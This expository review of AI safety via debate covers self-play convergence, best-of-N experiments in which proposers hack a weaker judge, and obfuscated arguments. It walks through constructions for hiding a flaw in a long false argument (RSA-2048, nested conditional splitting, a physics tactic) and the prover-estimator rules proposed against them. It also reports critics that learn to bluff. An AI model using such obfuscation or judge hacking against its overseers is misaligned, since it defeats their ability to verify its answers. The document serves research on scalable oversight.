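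The 2023 theorem is still the better answer to the original objection, because it proves that there is an honest strategy a machine could carry out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this justifies training by self-play, since the side with the right answer can expect a higher reward. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find that strategy.

### Whether training finds honest play

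Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to perfect play would also be close to honest, missing some arguments but not trying to mislead. They admitted that this was "far from a solid argument". One reason for doubt is that, if only winning counts, a losing debater has reason to try a misleading statement that usually backfires but occasionally works. They suggested that judges could give a score between −1 and 1 instead of naming a winner, which is more demanding for the judge but removes the incentive to take gambles that lower a debater's average score.

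Training may also cycle if honest debaters lose the ability to expose lies and lying starts to win again. A common remedy is to keep earlier versions of the system as opponents, so that debaters still face old tricks. The first version of AlphaGo trained this way, but its successors did not, and Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that predicts when self-play will converge.

If the verdict keeps changing until the debate ends, the reward depends mostly on who speaks last. Debaters then learn to save their attacks for the final turn, as the critics in Wells and colleagues' 2026 work did.

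With cross-examination, training may have no equilibrium to find. Suppose three countries all border one another, and Alice falsely claims that they can be coloured with two colours so that no neighbours match. Bob can ask each of two copies of Alice for the colour of one country. If Alice always uses the same colouring, Bob learns which neighbours match and catches her every time by asking about them. But if he keeps asking about that pair, Alice learns to give those two countries different colours. Whatever they do, one of them can gain by changing strategy, so they may keep changing indefinitely.

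Random choices solve this only if Alice's copies can coordinate. If they share one randomly chosen colouring, there is an equilibrium in which Bob catches her a third of the time. If each copy chooses separately, Alice can't reduce her risk of being caught below a half, but Bob can't guarantee catching her more than a third of the time. These two figures would have to match at an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, so there isn't one. The difficulty goes away if Bob can see which colouring Alice has in mind, because he can then always ask about the right pair. Irving and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2018 that each debater could read the other's internal activations. They thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

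A strict judge can cause trouble much earlier in training. Suppose a debater makes 20 claims, each honest half the time, and the judge rewards only arguments that are honest throughout. That happens about once in a million arguments, so the behaviour that training should reinforce almost never occurs. A debater that improves from 10 honest claims to 12 gets no reward. If each claim is honest 90% of the time, 12% of arguments pass, which is enough to learn from. Partial credit would help at the start, but it would also reward an argument that is dishonest only in the claims that matter. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "exploration guarantees" among the things debate still needs, meaning grounds for confidence that the debater will try the better strategies during training.

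### The cost of learning to argue

Even if training finds honest play, learning to argue may leave a system weaker than one trained in another way. Irving and colleagues gave several reasons to hope otherwise. Other training methods also need helper networks that developers discard afterwards. Looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think, so a strong system might learn to do it anyway. People also might not want to rely on answers that a system can't explain, even if those answers are slightly better.

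Another concern was training speed. A system that learns in a simulation can practise without waiting for people, but one trained through debate needs human verdicts, or at least a model that has learned to predict them.

So far, debate training appears to reduce accuracy only modestly. In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments, its accuracy came within three percentage points of that achieved by training on the correct answers. That is a demanding comparison, because developers have no correct answers to train on for the questions debate is meant to address. However, the experiments covered only mathematics and didn't measure whether the systems got worse at anything else.

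### Self-play against a fixed critic

Self-play was one of the original reasons for optimism about debate. As Alice improves, Bob has to improve to keep up, so each always has an opponent of about the right strength. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies the oversight of AI systems, tested whether this escalation adds anything.

The researchers used best-of-*N* selection instead of training any models. They generated many outputs and kept the one that scored highest. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether each solution was correct, and its probability of answering "yes" was the proposer's score.

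From this pool they could calculate what would happen with more or less selection on either side. If the solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance that the best of *n* random draws has rank *r* is

(*r* / 50)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1) / 50)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The top solution has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty. The critic's selection works the same way but favours the critiques that leave the proposer with the lowest score.

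The main experiments used 28 problems from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in Lean) on which Sonnet was right between 5% and 60% of the time. With no critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the visual puzzles. On the programming problems, it led to judge hacking, with the proposer winning more often while its accuracy fell.

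Adding a critic removed this effect on the programming problems and raised accuracy on the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs, even though the proposer won more often. On programming and puzzles, debate did better than a proposer with a matching allowance for extra thinking, so more text alone didn't explain the gains. On the Lean proofs, the extra thinking worked better than debate.

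Selecting the strongest critiques and rebuttals made almost no difference. On average, a proposer selected against an ordinary critic was about as accurate as one selected against the best of ten critiques. The pattern was similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 problems the researchers chose more randomly. But the estimates became noisier as selection increased, so the results don't rule out a small benefit or harm.

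The average also hides differences between problems. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, apparently because they were better at finding an input on which the program fails. In one of these problems, a token moves at random around a star-shaped network, and the program has to calculate the average number of moves it takes to visit every point. The most persuasive critique said that, for a star with two arms of length one, the program gives 6 when the correct answer is 4. The correct answer is actually 5, because the first move reaches one end and getting from there to the other end takes four more on average. The critique was right that the program was wrong, but its own answer was wrong too, and the judge still gave the proposer no chance of winning. This is only one example, but it shows that selecting for persuasive critiques can lead to the right verdict without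 sound reasoning.

The "fixed critic" in this study was also better than it sounds, because each solution's score was an average over 50 critiques, while a solution in real training might receive only one. In a follow-up, one of the researchers separated the effect of averaging over more critiques from the effect of choosing the harshest ones. Averaging over more critiques helped a lot, but choosing the harshest ones helped very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

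These results suggest that a developer could use a simpler method and train only the proposer, leaving the critic as it is. The critic then couldn't forget how to expose lies, which would remove one cause of the cycling between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues feared. It also wouldn't learn to bluff, as the critic did in the reinforcement-learning experiments. But the theoretical case for honesty requires an opponent that can answer any lie. A fixed critic's blind spots don't change, so a proposer that trains against it for long enough may find them.

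Best-of-*N* selection can't show whether that happens, because it never changes the model. Nothing carries over from one problem to the next, so a trick that works on every problem can't spread. Arcadia Alignment regards success in such tests as necessary but not sufficient for training to work. The researchers suspect that a stronger critic becomes useful only once the proposer has started to exploit the ordinary one, which it had hardly begun to do in their experiments.

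## False arguments whose error nobody can find

Most of the rules that OpenAI's team tried in 2019 and 2020 work only if the honest debater knows where the other side's mistake is. In February 2020, Barnes and colleagues wrote that their next problem, which they called the long computation problem, was arguments too "big" for either debater to understand. Their judges assumed that an argument was correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could win by making up a huge argument with a small flaw that the honest debater couldn't locate.

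By December, Barnes and Christiano were calling these obfuscated arguments, and they had no fix for them. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play can require computations no debater could carry out, so Barnes and Christiano didn't claim to have discovered the theoretical problem. They added evidence from the physics debates that people arguing in ordinary language could often construct such arguments for wrong answers, and that the results looked much like honest arguments. Dishonest debaters might therefore be able to use the method fairly generally, not just on a few unusual questions.

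### What the judge sees

In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. A few wrong steps are enough to make the argument fail, but it has so many steps that a random check would probably miss them. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A dishonest debater can claim that a long, correct argument contains a mistake he can't find. Suppose Alice defends a true answer with 1,000 correct steps, all of them necessary, and Bob insists that one is wrong but can't say which. In another debate, Alice defends a false answer with 1,000 necessary steps, one of them wrong, and Bob makes the same complaint, this time truthfully. If the judge checks 50 steps at random, all 50 will hold up in the first debate, and there is a 95% chance that all 50 will hold up in the second.

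The judge could tell the two debates apart by knowing whether Bob would have found a mistake if there were one. Sometimes he wouldn't have, and sometimes Alice doesn't know whether he would. Even when she does know, it may be only from long experience, which she can't turn into an argument. For example, an expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, but a judge can't check that feeling. One reader suggested that the honest debater should open a new debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted that it would work.

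### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano first illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A computer can quickly show that a number this size isn't prime, but finding its factors is so hard that a common form of encryption relies on the difficulty. The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any factors other than 1 and itself.

The honest debater runs a standard test showing that RSA-2048 isn't prime, and supports it by claiming that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma guarantees the test's result. The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 is prime. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so it is enough to rule out prime factors in that range. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* in the range and claims that there is no prime factor up to *X* and none between *X* and the square root.

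The honest debater knows from the test that one of these claims is false. But if *X* is well chosen, the factor is equally likely to be in either part of the range. Anyone who could always tell which part it was in could find it by halving the range about a thousand times. So the honest debater can say only that one of the two claims must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma and the test.

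Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look different. If the proof about the test contained a mistake, a capable opponent should be able to find it, but nobody expects an opponent to find the factors. A judge who understands this can trust the unrefuted proof without trusting the unrefuted search. One reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof, and for a proof this short the judge probably could. Barnes and Christiano expected the difference between the two kinds of argument to be less obvious in practice, and noted that people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

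### One false statement among many

Their second example uses formal logic and works for any false claim *F*. The dishonest debater needs a supply of other statements, each of which has an even chance of being true as far as anyone in the debate can tell. The debater picks one of them, *A*, and supports *F* with two claims:

- (1) *A*
- (2) If *A*, then *F*

In logic, "if *A*, then *F*" is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. Since *F* is false, claim 2 is false if *A* is true, and claim 1 is false if *A* isn't. The debater then supports both claims in turn, using two more uncertain statements, *B* and *C*:

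- (1.1) If *B*, then *A*
- (1.2) If (1.1) is true, then *A*
- (2.1) If *C*, then (2)
- (2.2) If (2.1) is true, then (2)

The truth of *A*, *B* and *C* determines which of the four is false:

| Case | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* true, *C* true | true | true | **false** | true |
| *A* true, *C* false | true | true | true | **false** |
| *A* false, *B* true | **false** | true | true | true |
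| *A* false, *B* false | true | **false** | true | true |

Exactly one statement is false in every case, and if *A*, *B* and *C* are independent, each of the four is false a quarter of the time. The odd wording of 1.2 and 2.2 prevents a second false statement. If the debater had split *A* into "*B*" and "if *B*, then *A*", *B* could be false even when *A* was true. With the wording above, a true claim always splits into two true ones, so further splits can change which statement is false but cannot add another.

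After ten splits there are 1,024 statements, one of them false. A judge who can check 100 at random would find it about 10% of the time. The dishonest debater needs to write only 20 statements, because the debate follows a single branch and each round adds two. An honest debater who guesses which branch to follow reaches the false statement in one debate out of 1,024.

The construction is artificial, because a judge would find ten nested layers of "if" odd and the statements don't get any easier to check. But it proves that a debater can spread the doubt about a false claim arbitrarily thinly across the statements without knowing where the error is.

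### Obfuscation in the physics debates

For physics questions, Barnes and Christiano describe a looser method. The dishonest debater looks for a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if that answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should make the wrong answer easier to defend if the judge accepts the claim. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then uses the same method to support both points. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that the wrong answer follows easily from them.

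As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could build a false argument with a hard-to-find error for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of each argument, it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and the researchers saw no easy way to find it except by checking every step. The tactic also works in free-text debates, but a dishonest debater needs it less there because evasion and ambiguity are easier.

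A judge might be able to recognise these arguments because nobody would have reached the answer that way, but this test might also rule out honest arguments. An honest debater's argument may differ from the reasoning that led to its answer. An expert who used an intuition or a shortcut, for example, has to either justify it to a judge who doesn't share it or lay out the full argument without it.

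Honest arguments also turned out to be long. Barnes and Christiano included two partial ones for comparison, each with about 30 claims and less than half written out. In an honest argument for a problem called "Three bergs", it took more than 20 claims to bring just one branch to a point where a judge could decide it. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had looked at claim 9, because its author hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. Repairing the argument would have meant going back to discuss all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

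The dishonest side can attack such an argument by doubting each step a little. In the partial trees, the largest disagreement about any claim at the end of a branch was between roughly 100% and 96%. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a probability of 99.9% and the dishonest one gives it 96%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the honest debater's advantage if the claim is true is

ln(0.999 / 0.96) ≈ 0.04,

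and its disadvantage if the claim is false is

ln(0.04 / 0.001) ≈ 3.69.

The honest debater therefore comes out ahead only if the judge is at least 3.69 / (3.69 + 0.04) ≈ 99% sure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect a judge to be that confident. Even if the judge is 99% sure of each step in an argument with 100 independent steps, all of which have to hold, the chance that the whole argument holds is only 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

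### Why limited debaters reach only MA

Barnes and Christiano never expected real systems to have the unlimited computing power that the PSPACE and NEXP results assume. But they had hoped that a system could use its own concepts to navigate an argument that would be exponentially long if written out for a person, and show the judge only the parts that mattered. They now called this hope overly optimistic, and concluded that if the debaters have only polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

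MA (Merlin–Arthur) is a complexity class much like NP, except that the checker may use randomness. Merlin writes down a complete proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time and reaches the right verdict with high probability. For debate, this means that an argument has to be short enough for the debaters to write out in full. But then they hardly need a debate, because a model that has learned to imitate a human checker could read every step. A reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments and then attack passages from each other's. One of the researchers replied that this was close to how they would run debates in practice, but that it could still only settle questions in MA.

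Within that limit, arguments can still be much too long for any person to read, as long as they are small compared with the computing power used in training. Random checks also work well for robust arguments, which fail only if many steps are wrong. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, checking 50 random steps will find an error in a failed argument more than 99% of the time. If a single wrong step is enough to ruin the argument, the same check finds it only 5% of the time.

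Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't rest on arguments this short or this robust. Experts are often right to be 90% confident of something without being able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson. They use concepts the layperson lacks, and may trust those concepts because they have worked in many earlier cases.

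Debate is poorly suited to checking knowledge of this kind, which comes from patterns in data rather than from step-by-step reasoning. Barnes and Christiano therefore turned to an approach called learning the prior, or imitative generalisation. A system searches for readable background assumptions that people find plausible and that help them predict known cases correctly. People then use the same assumptions to answer new questions. The aim is to trust what a model has learned in general instead of checking each conclusion by debate. Barnes and Christiano expected to learn more about this approach from theory and machine learning experiments than from debates between people.

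Amplification has a similar weakness. It may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and people can't always tell the resulting tree of subquestions from a good one without expanding all of it.

The evidence that obfuscation is a practical problem consisted of examples the researchers had constructed themselves. When a reader asked whether they had shown the transcripts to other experts, who might have spotted the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". According to the reply, such experiments would be welcome, but people may not be naturally good at a tactic that AI models could learn. Even if human experts found the flaws easily, models might be able to hide them better.

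### Ngo's reply

In his January 2021 post in favour of debate, Ngo said he wasn't too discouraged. The physics problems are deliberately counterintuitive and sometimes confuse people with physics doctorates. People who can solve such a problem in one way often can't evaluate a different approach, so confusing transcripts are weak evidence about debates on subjects that both debaters know thoroughly. He thought experts might learn to refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks of practice on everyday physics.

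This would be fairly easy to test by giving the published arguments to physicists before and after such practice. If they did better afterwards, that would suggest the honest debaters had lacked expertise. It would not rule out obfuscation at the limits of the experts' knowledge, where people would most want help from an AI system.

Ngo also pointed out that the debaters weren't allowed to make empirical predictions. In his rough summary of intellectual history, people argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics, then made rapid progress once they began testing predictions. An observation can settle a question however complicated the arguments about it are. For example, anyone can melt an ice cube in a full glass of water and see whether the glass overflows. Ngo expected testing predictions to help with dangerous actions too, because their consequences are verifiable.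 But it helps only if some consequences appear before the harm does.

Ngo's other objection was that OpenAI's team was too ambitious in trying to use debate to get at everything a model knows, since even cooperative people can't explain everything they know. Researchers already knew that debate fails on some problems, such as breaking certain cryptographic functions, so the question was how many interesting problems it fails on. Ngo thought debate would be useful if it gave reliable access to even part of a model's knowledge. This view is compatible with Barnes and Christiano's conclusion but sets a lower standard for success.

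### Debate with a prover and an estimator

In June 2025, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, proposed rules meant to deal with obfuscation. Their earlier scheme, doubly-efficient debate, required Alice to write out the whole argument. The new rules return to splitting a claim and following one branch, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, rather than find the mistake.

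1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits her claim into a small number of subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. His estimate for one subclaim can depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. It becomes the claim for the next round, and she splits it in turn.
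5. After each split, the rules compare Bob's earlier estimate for the claim with the probability that his new estimates imply. If the earlier one was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If she named the wrong direction, she loses in the same proportion.
6. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly, and the rules compare Bob's estimate with the verdict.

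Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The possible payments grow from round to round. Alice also receives a small opening payment, which is larger on average when Bob gives her answer a higher probability.

Suppose Alice obfuscates by supporting a false answer with ten subclaims that must all be true for the answer to hold. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to choose one to attack and would have lost nine times out of ten. Under the new rules, he gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. He can add that if the first nine are true, the tenth is certainly false, so his estimates are consistent with his opening view that the answer is false.

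Alice has to pick a subclaim and say which way the 90% is off. Suppose she says it is too low and the judge settles the matter immediately. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1, and once it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" does no better. She could make money only if she knew something about where the error is, and then the argument wouldn't be obfuscated.

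Code review works similarly. A reviewer often can't find the bug but can tell which parts of the code are likely to contain one, and can ask for tests. A programmer who has written one enormous, tangled function doesn't know where the bugs are either, so the reviewer can assign low probabilities with little risk that the programmer will prove any particular estimate wrong.

### Arguments that survive a little doubt

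These rules make debate harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can also spread doubt over a true argument. Suppose her answer is right and Bob gives it a 0% chance of being true. If it depends on five subclaims that must all be true, he can pretend that exactly one of them is false and give each an 80% chance. His error on each subclaim is then only 20 percentage points, and he can divide it by five again in every later round. If a person judges a claim after ten rounds, Bob's error on it is about one in ten million.

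He can't do this as easily if Alice's five subclaims are separate pieces of evidence and any three are enough. To deny her answer, he has to treat at least three of them as false, so at least one of his estimates must be off by 60 points or more. Alice picks that one. If each later argument has the same form, at least three fifths of the error remains after each round. After ten rounds, the error is still about 0.6 percentage points, which is small but 59,000 times as large as in the other case.

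The stability condition formalizes this difference. An argument is *ρ*-stable if errors of at most *ε* in the subclaims can cause an error of at most *ρε* in the claim they support. The value of *ρ* is 5 when five subclaims must all hold, and 5/3 for the argument in which any three of five true subclaims suffice. The payments grow by a factor of *ρ* in each round, so Bob loses at least as much as he gained earlier when his estimates finally have to match the truth. The paper's original version defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition.

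In the corrected proof, *d* is the number of times the debate splits a claim and *η* is an error margin that can be as small as one likes. There are two guarantees:

- If Alice can correctly answer the question and every subclaim, and her argument is *ρ*-stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff below *p*/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*, where *p* is the share of questions she answers correctly.

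Alice therefore earns about twice as much if she is always right as she does if she is right half the time. Suppose she can answer every subclaim on 99% of questions, and her argument is stable on 99% of questions. If *η* is small enough and both sides play close to their best, with Bob adapting to Alice's strategy, she gets fewer than 5% of questions wrong.

Stability also determines how long training takes, because the number of debates needed to get a useful signal grows in proportion to *ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. Leaving out constant factors, ten splits take about 165 debates when any three of five subclaims suffice and nearly 10 million when all five must hold. The second number is no fewer than ordinary debate would need if Bob picked subclaims at random, so the new rules save very little work on long arguments in which every step has to be right.

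One way to make an argument stable is to gather enough independent evidence for each claim and take a majority vote. But the rules can't check whether the evidence is independent. Ten studies that used the same faulty data would count as ten votes, which can let a false answer through. Apart from this case, a lack of stability makes debate less useful but not less safe, because Bob can still defeat false arguments but will also defeat some true ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters might use computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keep the new rules for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

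### What Bob needs to know

The guarantee against false arguments rests on a proof that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, but the proof gives no usable way to train him. It constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly adjusting his probabilities until Alice can no longer tell them from the truth. Each adjustment uses the true answers, which nobody has, so *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that the procedure "cannot be run". Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such a Bob.

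His size also grows quickly with the number of subclaims per round, *q*. The bound in the corrected proof includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, which is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten, so Alice has to split each claim into just a few subclaims.

Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that explains the paper, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory treats them as having the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He thought that if Bob could also see Alice's reasoning or context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the debate in ways Bob can't defend against.

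Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as rating cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. Alice, the debater who writes the subclaims, could word them so that the human's judgements are inconsistent, then penalise Bob whichever way he answers. Irving agreed that systematic human error was a big issue. Such error can make the conclusion wrong even if someone checks every branch of the argument, so choosing branches better may not help.

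### How much of the problem is left

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics, but she commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the work shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title a bit misleading and expected a later version to change it, but the July 2026 version did not. Irving replied that he agreed with her. Brown-Cohen and Irving also acknowledge in the post that the work doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

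Jacob Pfau, another debate researcher, asked why Barnes didn't consider the new rules a bigger advance. If they stop false arguments from winning, he argued, the only remaining problem is that some true arguments lose. Barnes replied that this had always been the problem, because anyone can stop obfuscated arguments from winning by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The 2020 post was about how to accept honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the new rules could do that for the post's examples.

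Barnes seems right on this point. The honest physics arguments were long and depended on many steps, and the stability condition excludes such arguments or makes them very laborious to verify. But the new rules are still better than rejecting all long arguments, because an honest debater can win with a long argument if it is stable.

Barnes thought the problem might be manageable for two reasons. First, it might rarely come up, since she thought it quite possible that her recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. Second, it was plausible that the honest debaters in 2020 had used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. But she thought it was easy to find cases where a model knows something without having a compact, stable argument for it. Christiano's example is unsupervised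 translation, in which a system learns to translate without seeing any translated texts.

Alternatively, someone might find rules for judging whether the debaters could locate a flaw if there were one. The two RSA-2048 arguments differ in this respect as well as in length. Mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly see whether a proposed lemma is right, but they have no similar way to tell which range contains a factor. With such rules, people could trust some honest arguments that are both long and fragile, but they still couldn't verify knowledge for which no human-understandable argument exists.

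Irving thought experiments since the original work had been too small, in various ways, to detect obfuscation, and he wanted new data sets designed to look for it. Pfau proposed asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. It is unclear what independent evidence of naturalness would look like, so these questions are a good test of the stability condition.

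### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on a version of these rules, using reading comprehension questions from QuALITY. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split the claim into subclaims, the estimator assigned probabilities, and the prover chose which subclaim to pursue. At the end of the branch, a stronger model (GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) acted as the oracle, judging the last claim several times and taking a majority vote.

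The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Training lasted up to 100 iterations, with three debates per claim. The estimator was updated after every iteration and the prover after every fifth, so that the prover would face an opponent that had adapted to it, as the theorem assumes. The estimator was trained to minimise its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The prover was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

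Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score varied widely. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. By one measure, its behaviour hardly moved from the original model's, so an untrained prover would probably have done about as well. Guan and Hou also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, but the Brier score still fluctuated and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The largest model took four days to run 120 iterations.

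In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next one had little to do with the first. The estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%, even though it could read the story.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. The rules may reward honesty at equilibrium, but gradient-based training doesn't necessarily reach that equilibrium. In their account, the failures reinforced one another. Badly chosen subclaims made the oracle's verdicts noisy, and the noise kept the estimator from learning accurate probabilities, which left the prover without a clear reward to learn from. They argue that this problem is structural and not just a result of using small models.

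The evidence for that last claim is weak. The prover barely changed, so the experiment can't show where successful training would have led, and it doesn't support the abstract's statement that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The estimator had more help than the theory allows, because it was trained on the oracle's labels for subclaims, whereas under the original rules a person judges only the last claim. It still couldn't learn, which suggests that these models were too weak for the task. Guan and Hou list model size, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes. They describe a comparison with ordinary debate, in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack, but report no results for it.

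They also didn't test obfuscation. None of their debates contained a deliberately hidden flaw, and the arguments were so short that one would have been easy to find. They recommend making the oracle reliable first, then training the estimator on well-formed subclaims before it faces a prover that is also learning. They would try long arguments with hidden errors only after that.

Kenton and colleagues trained debaters more successfully, but their work doesn't fill this gap. Their debaters didn't split solutions into a tree of subclaims, and the experiment didn't measure the ability to find a hidden error in a long argument.
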